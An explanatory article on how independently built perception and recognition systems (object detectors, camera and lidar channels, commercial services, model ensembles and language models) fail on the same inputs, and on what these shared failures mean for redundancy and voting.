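A car's perception system has to find objects as well as name them. An object detector takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the object's true outline closely enough.

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all recall levels, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over all object classes.

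Missed objects are a particular problem for a system with several detectors. If two detectors miss a tyre on the road, both report an empty road, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. Comparison can be more useful with two classifiers that fail on the same photograph, because they may give different wrong labels.

### Natural Adversarial Objects

In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues did for detectors roughly what ImageNet-A had done for classifiers. They ran about 1.9 million OpenImages photographs through EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on the 80 object classes in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They kept the photographs in which the detector was more than 80% confident in a box that had the wrong label or matched no labelled object. They did not look for missed objects, which are common in crowded scenes.

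This left 43,860 photographs. Annotators then removed photographs with wrong official labels or with objects that were blurred, partly hidden or hard to classify, which left 7,934. The table shows the mAP of seven detectors, all trained on COCO. The last column ignores boxes around objects outside COCO's 80 classes, such as sharks.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Ignoring unfamiliar objects |
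|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7, used for the selection | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

The failures transferred to RetinaNet and YOLOv3, which have different designs from EfficientDet-D7 and played no part in the selection. They lost about 70% of their scores, compared with 74.5% for EfficientDet-D7, and ended up with lower scores than it did. Faster R-CNN was the exception, because it did slightly better than on COCO when the unfamiliar objects were removed. False alarms on those objects therefore explain its whole loss.

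The drop probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The new photographs contain about 1.3 labelled objects each, compared with 7.4 in COCO, so a single false box lowers precision more. The scores also don't show whether two detectors drew the same wrong box.

Lau and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in COCO. For example, COCO has no "fish" class and therefore few underwater pictures. Detectors trained on it label fish "bird" and sharks "airplane". When the researchers compared their photographs with COCO's using features from a separate network, theirs clustered in regions where COCO has few. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't retrain a detector on pictures that fill the gaps.

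Background cues seem to matter less here than they did for the classifiers that mistook feeders for hummingbirds. Mask R-CNN's confidence hardly changed when Lau and colleagues replaced the background. Scrambling patches inside the bounding box reduced EfficientDet-D7's confidence only modestly. These detectors apparently rely on small details of the object and ignore surroundings that could have prevented the error, such as the water around an object they labeled "airplane".

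### CODA: rare objects on real roads

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,500 scenes from driving recordings made in Germany, Singapore and China. Each scene contains at least one object that blocks the car's path or is about to. That object is either an unusual kind of thing, such as a dog or a stroller, or an unusual example of a common kind.

Most of the scenes came from a set of a million. The researchers used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to locate objects near the car. They discarded background such as buildings and anything a camera detector recognised as a common road user. This left a tenth of the scenes, from which they chose by hand.

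They tested six detector designs, each trained on three driving datasets. The table shows average recall, which is the share of objects detected, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a predicted box must fit the object.

| Detector | Trained on SODA10M | Trained on BDD100K | Trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 11.9% | 12.8% | 8.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.8% | 10.7% | 6.8% |
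| Cascade R-CNN | 8.3% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 7.2% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 6.4% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN with a Swin transformer | 8.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
| Range on ordinary test pictures | 47–53% | 40–44% | 47–50% |

Filtering the scenes with a detector made CODA only slightly harder. The best detector's recall was 12.8% on the whole set and 10.2% on the filtered part.

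Li and colleagues did not report which objects several detectors missed, but the detectors must have missed many of the same ones. When a predicted box needed only 50% overlap with the labeled box to count, the RetinaNets trained on SODA10M and BDD100K found 25.2% and 23.2% of the objects. Even if they never found the same object, more than half of the objects were missed by both.

The detectors fail on the same objects mainly because their class lists are similar. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the usual lists, and training usually treats unlisted objects as background. Developers who never exchange data may therefore all train their detectors to ignore a dog, because their lists all include cars, pedestrians and cyclists but not dogs. BDD100K has the longest class list of the three datasets, and most designs did best when trained on it.

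The class list doesn't fully explain the low recall, because average recall was only 19% to 35% even on common classes such as cars and pedestrians. All the detectors except the Swin version started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so they were only partly independent.

### Newer detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors accept class names as text, so in principle they can detect any object a user names. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) tested four of them on pictures of roadside infrastructure. Without further training, their mAP ranged from 10.4 to 18.0. The best, MM-Grounding DINO, scored 28.9 when boxes needed only 50% overlap, and 83.1 after training on roadside pictures. The objects were evidently recognisable, but the original training had not prepared the detectors for them. All four were trained on the same two collections,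 Objects365 and GoldG, so they too could miss the same objects.

Unusual viewpoints cause similar failures. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best detector found 24.7% of objects in unaltered aerial pictures, and each of the others found less than a third as many. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted artificial objects into street photographs and found that misses clustered at particular positions in a scene. This evidence is weaker because the pictures were altered.

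Researchers now also use CODA to test vision-language models. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) scored several on describing CODA scenes and suggesting how to drive, and Qwen3-VL gave the best suggestions among the existing models. These scores are for written answers, so they are not comparable with the 2022 recall figures. None of these averages shows how often two newer detectors miss the same object.

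### Fog, rain and low sun

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes new kinds of object from changed conditions, and defines both relative to the training data. Bad weather changes the conditions, but it can also remove information from the image. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, every network given that image will miss the pedestrian, regardless of its training. Such an image is not a natural adversarial example, because people can't see the pedestrian in it either.

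The usual remedy is to add another kind of sensor, such as lidar or radar, which uses radio waves. How much this helps depends on the weather:

- **Fog:** Camera pictures lose contrast, and droplets scatter lidar's laser pulses. According to *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), fog that cuts visibility below 50 metres limits lidar to about 25 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under two seconds. Fog scatters automotive radar little, but radar is poor at telling exactly in which direction an object lies.
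- **Rain and snow:** Lidar loses distant points and picks up false ones near the sensor. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) reports that several lidar detectors with different designs all became less accurate in real rain. Spray from other vehicles' wheels presumably has a similar effect.
- **Low sun:** Direct sunlight can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. Lidar is also less sensitive to surrounding light than a camera, because it supplies its own.

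Lidar can therefore cover for a camera in glare, but much less reliably in dense fog.

### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Measuring how often sensors fail together requires testing them on the same scenes. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the separate miss rates.

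| Distance from the car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The detectors missed the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, even among objects at similar distances. Overall, kappa is about 0.39, compared with about 0.7 for the ImageNet networks that Meding and colleagues trained. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but different sensors seem to reduce shared errors.

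The camera found objects that lidar missed mainly when they were small. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Lidar made up for the camera's misses on distant trucks, which are large enough to reflect laser pulses from far away, and did so more often behind the car than in front. But when an object was more than 50 metres away and reflected fewer than five laser points, both detectors missed it about nine times out of ten.

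A "miss" here includes a box in the wrong place, and a detector that misses an object in one frame may find it in the next, so these figures are not crash rates. When Cao and colleagues substituted stronger detectors, the share of objects that both detectors missed fell, though the camera still did better on the same kinds of object. They did not analyse weather or lighting, so the table shows the effect of distance and size but not of fog.

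Adding a second camera detector would probably help less than adding lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that the factors associated with missed pedestrians, especially distance, were very similar across camera detectors but varied more across lidar detectors.

### Crashes under investigation

Regulators have investigated crashes in these conditions. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. In 2021, Tesla had begun phasing out the radar it used alongside cameras.

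NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises the first phase of the agency's investigation, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. It describes problems in glare and in airborne obscurants, which would include fog and dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

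These crashes show that glare and poor visibility can make a deployed system fail, but they involved only one company's system. To find out whether independently trained models share the failure, researchers would have to run the same frames through several companies' models. The investigation doesn't establish whether radar would have prevented the crashes.

### What a shared cause does to redundancy

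Suppose a car has two channels, each a sensor with its own detector, and each fails on 1 frame in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 frame in 1,000,000. If a tenth of each channel's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as dense fog, that makes both fail at once, then both fail on about 1 frame in 10,000.

| In one million frames | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause |
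|---|---|---|
| Each channel fails | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both fail because of the shared cause | 0 | 100 |
| Both fail by coincidence | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both fail in total | 1 | about 101 |

The two channels now fail together on about 1 frame in 10,000, a hundred times as often as before, although neither has become less reliable on its own. Making the other 900 failures of each channel ten times rarer would barely help, because the 100 shared failures would remain. Adding a third channel that also fails in fog would not remove them either.

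Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small failure rate p, whose failures have correlation ρ:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this again gives about 1 in 10,000. When two models are equally accurate, ρ equals kappa. The researchers trained pairs of simple networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. Even with separate training pictures and different designs, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.65. In the example, a correlation of 0.6 would make joint failure 600 times as common as independence predicts. But these networks failed on at least a tenth of their test pictures, and much rarer failures may be less correlated.

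The shared cause doesn't have to defeat both channels every time. Suppose bad weather affects 1% of frames, each channel fails on 10% of those and on no others, and their failures within bad weather are independent. Each channel then fails on 1 frame in 1,000, and both still fail together on 1 in 10,000. This is Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, with weather as the source of difficulty.

#### The argument that sensors fail in different ways

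Redundancy is attractive partly because it promises to make safety easier to prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one dangerous perception error per billion hours, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly. It proposes three subsystems with a majority vote. If each misses a danger with probability p, and any two miss it together at most c times as often as independence predicts, then

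P(the vote misses a danger) ≤ 3cp²

If c is small, about 100,000 examples per subsystem would be enough, rather than a billion. In the two-channel example above, though, c is about 100.

The 2017 proposal acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors' errors would still be nearly independent because cameras would miss real objects while lidar would report false ones. Lidar does pick up false points in rain and snow, but dense fog also shortens its range, so both sensors can miss the same distant car. The proposal adds that a car whose sensors report danger everywhere would slow down. Slowing down would help if lidar raised false alarms, but the car would have no such warning if lidar returned no points from the road ahead.

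### Measuring the shared tenth

To estimate the shared tenth, a team needs recordings in which both sensors captured the same scene at the same moment, and correct labels that do not depend on either detector. It would run each channel separately and calculate how often one fails when the other does. Recording visibility, rainfall and the position of the sun would help identify the cause.

In the example, a million frames should contain about 100 joint failures. At ten frames per second, that is only 28 hours of driving. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a single foggy drive could supply all 100, in which case the team would have observed only one event. If the shared cause occurs in one hour of driving out of 10,000, a 1,000-hour test has about a 90% chance of missing it. The team would then see almost no joint failures and might wrongly conclude that the channels are independent.

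Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it would take to prove that a perception system is safer than human drivers. In their most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as the direct test, which cancels the saving. The favourable case also treats frames ten metres apart as independent, which is optimistic because weather may not change for many kilometres.

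Teams can instead seek out bad weather. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded camera, lidar and radar signals from the same target vehicle in adjustable artificial rain and fog, by day and by night. Experiments like this could show how often channels fail together in a given density of fog. A team would then multiply that rate by how often such fog occurs where the car will drive. This works only for causes the team already suspects, and real examples are scarce. Weather hides the entire camera picture in only nine of the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a set of driving recordings that includes heavy snow, rain and fog (*RAF*, 2026).

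## Separately built systems used together: commercial services and model votes

A car developer can test its camera and lidar detectors side by side, but nobody has that control over recognition services sold by competing companies. If one service misreads a photograph, the user can switch to another, but switching helps only if the other service reads it correctly. Similarly, a vote among several companies' models corrects one model's error only if enough of the others read the photograph correctly.

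### Three commercial services on the same faces

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often competing services fail on the same input. They used records from an audit that ran commercial services on public test sets every year from 2020 to 2022. In the image task, services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ classified each face as showing one of seven emotions. The fourth column of the table is the product of the three error rates.

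| Test set | Photographs | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 15,300 | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AFNET | 287,400 | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| EXPW | 31,500 | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ | 6,400 | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

All three services failed together about four to six times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The table also implies that when the most accurate service was wrong, both of the others were wrong too in 42% to 67% of cases, compared with 10% to 13% under independence. When the best service fails, a user therefore has much less to gain from switching to another than the error rates suggest. The services may have named different wrong emotions when they failed together.

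Facial emotion is partly a matter of opinion, which can inflate these figures. If six annotators see fear in a face and four see surprise, the official label is "fear", and three services that answer "surprise" all count as wrong. Toups and colleagues checked this on FER+, where ten people labelled each photograph. The services failed together more often on photographs where the annotators disagreed more. But joint failures also exceeded the independence baseline on photographs with no disagreement, and the ratio of measured to expected failures was highest where disagreement was low. Subjective labels therefore explain only some of the shared failures on FER+.

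The audit's speech tests support this, because a spoken digit has one correct answer. On one set of digits, services from IBM, Google and Microsoft were all wrong on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected from their error rates if they erred independently. Some of those recordings may have been noisy.

Toups and colleagues also calculated how much harder some inputs would have to be than others for difficulty alone to explain the results. In the best fits, about a quarter of the inputs were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average for every service. They call these values extreme, but Meding and colleagues found an even sharper split between easy and hard pictures on ImageNet. The fit doesn't show why the hard inputs are hard. Shared training data or pretrained parts could be the reason, but the companies disclose too little about their services for outsiders to test this.

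#### Improvements that left the shared failures in place

When commercial services improved, they were less likely to fix errors that both competitors also made than to fix their other errors. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, across 11 test sets of images, speech and text. Inputs that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors that the service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

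In one case, Amazon's error rate on a set of customer reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the number of reviews that all three services got wrong did not change. The new version corrected 78 of these shared errors and made new errors on 78 other reviews that both competitors already got wrong.

This pattern can arise without the companies copying one another. If some inputs are hard for every service, an improved service will usually fix its errors on easier inputs first, and its competitors already get most of those right. Some shared "failures" may also come from wrong official labels, which no improvement to a service could fix. Either way, a falling error rate at one company is poor evidence that users have a better fallback.

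### Skin lesions: two models and two doctors

Toups and colleagues also compared two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two dermatologists at judging whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant. The labels came from biopsies. Because there are only two possible answers, any models or doctors who misjudge the same photograph give the same wrong answer.

The pair of doctors and the pair of models each failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the doctors' outcomes matched more than the models' did. Both doctors were wrong on 155 photographs, or 24%, although independent errors at their accuracies would produce at most about 12%. A second doctor's opinion is therefore not an independent check either. In image tests, by contrast, Geirhos and colleagues found that people shared fewer errors with one another than networks did. Some photographs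 may not show whether a lesion is malignant, and dermatologists learn to look for the same signs, which could explain the doctors' shared errors.

On the 356 photographs that both doctors judged correctly, the two models failed together about as often as expected by chance. The excess joint failures came from photographs that at least one doctor got wrong, so most of them probably do not involve natural adversarial examples, which people can read easily. Where both doctors were wrong, the models were both wrong and both right more often than expected. This may be because both models tend to give the same answer when a picture is unclear, and that answer is right for some lesions and wrong for others.

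The models' shared failures also depended on skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline, while for the lightest skin they were both wrong 1.5 points less often. The doctors showed no significant difference. A shortage of images of dark skin in both models' training data could explain this result, but the study did not test that. The study compared only two models and two doctors, so the comparison may not hold for others.

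### Seventeen models vote on questions about pictures

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined the answers of 17 vision-language models, whereas the commercial services did not work together. The models came from eight families, each sharing an architecture, training data and pretraining method. They answered short questions about pictures from three test sets: 20,001 everyday questions from VQAv2, 5,000 questions from TextVQA that require reading text in the picture, and 12,578 questions from GQA about how the objects in a scene relate.

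The standard vote weights each model by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy, so better models count for more. On VQAv2, this vote scored 86.7%, only 0.4 points above the best single model. Choosing the best available answer to every question would have scored 95.1%, but that requires knowing which model is right.

The table shows why 16 additional models helped so little. The last column gives the results of a vote that counts model families instead of individual models. The first row is below 100% because VQAv2 gives partial credit when its ten annotators disagree.

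| VQAv2 questions | Share of questions | Score of the standard vote | Score with one vote per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model right | 41.6% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Best model and majority right | 47.7% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Best model right but outvoted | 2.5% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Best model wrong, some others right | 7.1% | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| Every model wrong | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The vote gained about 2.2 points on questions that the best model got wrong, but lost about 2.0 points on questions where the others outvoted it. The vote scored slightly below the best single model on GQA, but helped by three points on TextVQA.

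All 17 models failed on about 220 of the VQAv2 questions. If their errors were independent, this would essentially never happen. Ambiguous questions probably account for some of these failures, since they lower every model's score.

### How many independent voters is a group worth?

Suppose n models each score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with variance v, and the scores of any two models have correlation r. The variance of their average score is then v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. If the models were independent, it would be v / n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) defines the effective number of voters as the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance:

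effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is called the Kish formula, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

On VQAv2, Bugaud found an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. The 0.53 figure is the relevant one for separately built systems, because five of the 17 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and naturally share many errors. With r = 0.53, 17 models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent voters. Eight models, one from each family, would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more such models could never raise this above 1.9. This agrees with Bugaud's finding that a vote among the best model from each family scored 86.6%, almost the same as a vote among all 17.

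Bugaud reports a higher effective number, 2.86, from a different measure called the participation ratio. It starts from a table of the correlations between all pairs of models and breaks it down into separate patterns of variation. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much of the models' variation it explains. The ratio is

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ... + λₙ²)

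The ratio is 17 if all 17 patterns are equally important and 1 if a single pattern explains all the variation. It was 3.59 on TextVQA and 2.49 on GQA. On VQAv2, one pattern explained 58% of the variation, probably because some questions are hard for nearly all the models.

The two measures differ because the participation ratio is the Kish formula with the average *squared* correlation in place of r. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the participation ratio gives a higher figure whenever models share errors only partly. The Kish figure is more useful for voting because it directly measures how much averaging reduces random variation.

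#### Why the number does not determine the vote's accuracy

Two groups with the same effective number can differ greatly in how often their votes are right. In an invented example, every model in two large groups is wrong on 22.5% of photographs, and the correlation is 0.29 in both. In the first group, half of the photographs are easy for every model, and each model has a 45% chance of failing on each of the others. A large enough vote is almost always right, because each model is more likely to be right than wrong on every photograph. In the second group, every model fails on the same 8% or so of photographs and has a 16% chance of failing on each of the rest. The vote is therefore wrong on at least that 8%, however many models are added.

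*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that as a group grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the share of cases in which some shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* likewise cautions that the effective number alone does not determine how much voting helps. To predict the gain, an operator also needs to know how many inputs most of the models get wrong.

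### One vote per family

In Bugaud's family-weighted vote, the models within each of eight families first vote on a family answer. The families then vote, with weights that depend on each family's accuracy.

Suppose the five Qwen2.5-VL models, both Qwen3-VL models and both Idefics models give the same wrong answer, while the other eight models are right. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins nine votes to eight. But the nine models come from three families and the other eight come from five, so with one vote per family the right answer wins five to three.

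On questions where the best model had been outvoted, the family vote raised the score from 0 to 26.0%. The gain on such questions was 18 points in TextVQA and 24 in GQA. These gains look larger than they are because the standard vote scores zero on these questions by definition, so no other rule could do worse. Where all the models were wrong, the family vote recovered nothing, since it can only choose among the answers the models give.

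The family vote also introduced errors on easier questions, where weak families sometimes outvoted a strong one. On VQAv2 it corrected 375 wrong answers but made 404 right answers wrong, so its overall score fell slightly, from 86.70% to 86.57%. Giving accurate families more weight raised the score to 87.19%, but it lowered the TextVQA score by 0.6 points because it reduced Qwen2.5-VL's influence. Qwen2.5-VL is especially good at reading text, while two models from other families, InternVL3 and Phi-4, scored below 50% on TextVQA.

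A milder correction, which reduces the weight of models from large families without limiting each family to one vote, improved all three scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Bugaud also trained a program to choose among the models' answers. This raised the score by 0.7 points on VQAv2, 0.6 on TextVQA and 2.5 on GQA, but the program needs labelled training examples. All these methods help when a minority of models has the right answer. To reduce the number of questions that every model gets wrong, an operator needs models with different weaknesses.

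### Which differences reduce shared errors

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested which differences between models matter most. They compared a ResNet-50 with other models of similar ImageNet accuracy (74% to 78%), so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. After making the models' confidence levels comparable, they combined each pair by averaging the two models' scores for each class. The "both wrong" column is calculated from the published accuracies. If the models' errors were independent, it would be about 6% for every pair.

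| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 8.5% | 20% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 10.8% | 19% | 77.7% |
| SimCLR | Learned first without labels | 12.8% | 18% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (a transformer) | 14.7% | 17% | 78.9% |
| Small CLIP with a layer trained on ImageNet | Web data and training method | 16.9% | 16% | 80.4% |
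| Large CLIP, zero-shot | Web data and training method | 21.4% | 13% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Web data and training method | 23.0% | 13% | 83.4% |

ALIGN is a Google model that, like CLIP, learned from web pictures and their captions. Pairing ResNet-50 with ALIGN raised accuracy by about seven points, although ALIGN alone is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50. Combining two ResNet-50s trained from different starting points gained only about one point. Kappa measures how far two models' errors coincide beyond chance. The figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.77 for the two ResNet-50s and 0.37 for ResNet-50 and ALIGN.

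Changing the data and the training method together reduced shared errors much more than changing the architecture did. Even so, ResNet-50 and ALIGN were wrong on the same image about twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The effects of the data and the method are also hard to separate, because the models whose errors overlapped least with ResNet-50's differed from it in both.

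Some of the lower overlap may come from new but avoidable errors. For example, an ambiguous class name can cause a zero-shot model to fail but does not affect ResNet-50. Such errors reduce the overlap without making ALIGN better at the photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. But the pair's higher accuracy shows that many of the differences were useful. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP tended to do better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature.

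They also found that a weaker model can help a stronger one if its training was different enough. Starting with a model that was 82.9% accurate and adding only models below 78%, they reached 86.7%. By contrast, among the 66 ImageNet-trained models that Mania and Sra compared, the weaker model of a pair was rarely right where the stronger one was wrong.

### More accurate models can share more errors

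Language models give a larger sample of separately built systems, although evidence from text applies only indirectly to photographs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In results from Helm, a Stanford project that tests language models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. In results from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

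More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm results, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face results, high accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 language models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers.

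One explanation is that the few questions accurate models still get wrong are unusual. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to correct than others, and good models may converge on those. Mistakes in the official answers would also lead good models to give the same answer and be marked wrong, as happens on ImageNet. The trend therefore does not prove that better models share more blind spots, but it does mean that choosing the most accurate model from each company may not give a diverse group.

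In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the Kish formula, the nine were worth 2.2 independent voters. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced this to 1.9. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli concludes that the difficulty of the items explains little of this, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. Items that people find easy may still be hard for models, as many ImageNet photographs are.

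Shared errors also matter to people whom several systems judge separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all errors.

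The newest evidence on pictures is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 recent models from eight companies on 522 questions about images and videos. The questions require a simple inference, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% of them correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Guo and colleagues sorted the models' failures into 11 causes, such as missing a decisive visual detail. Among questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failures on a question had the same cause.

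That figure partly reflects the questions asked. A model that is wrong about whether a car would fit has usually misjudged a size, however it was trained. The models could also fail for the same reason and still give different answers, which would show up in a comparison of their outputs.
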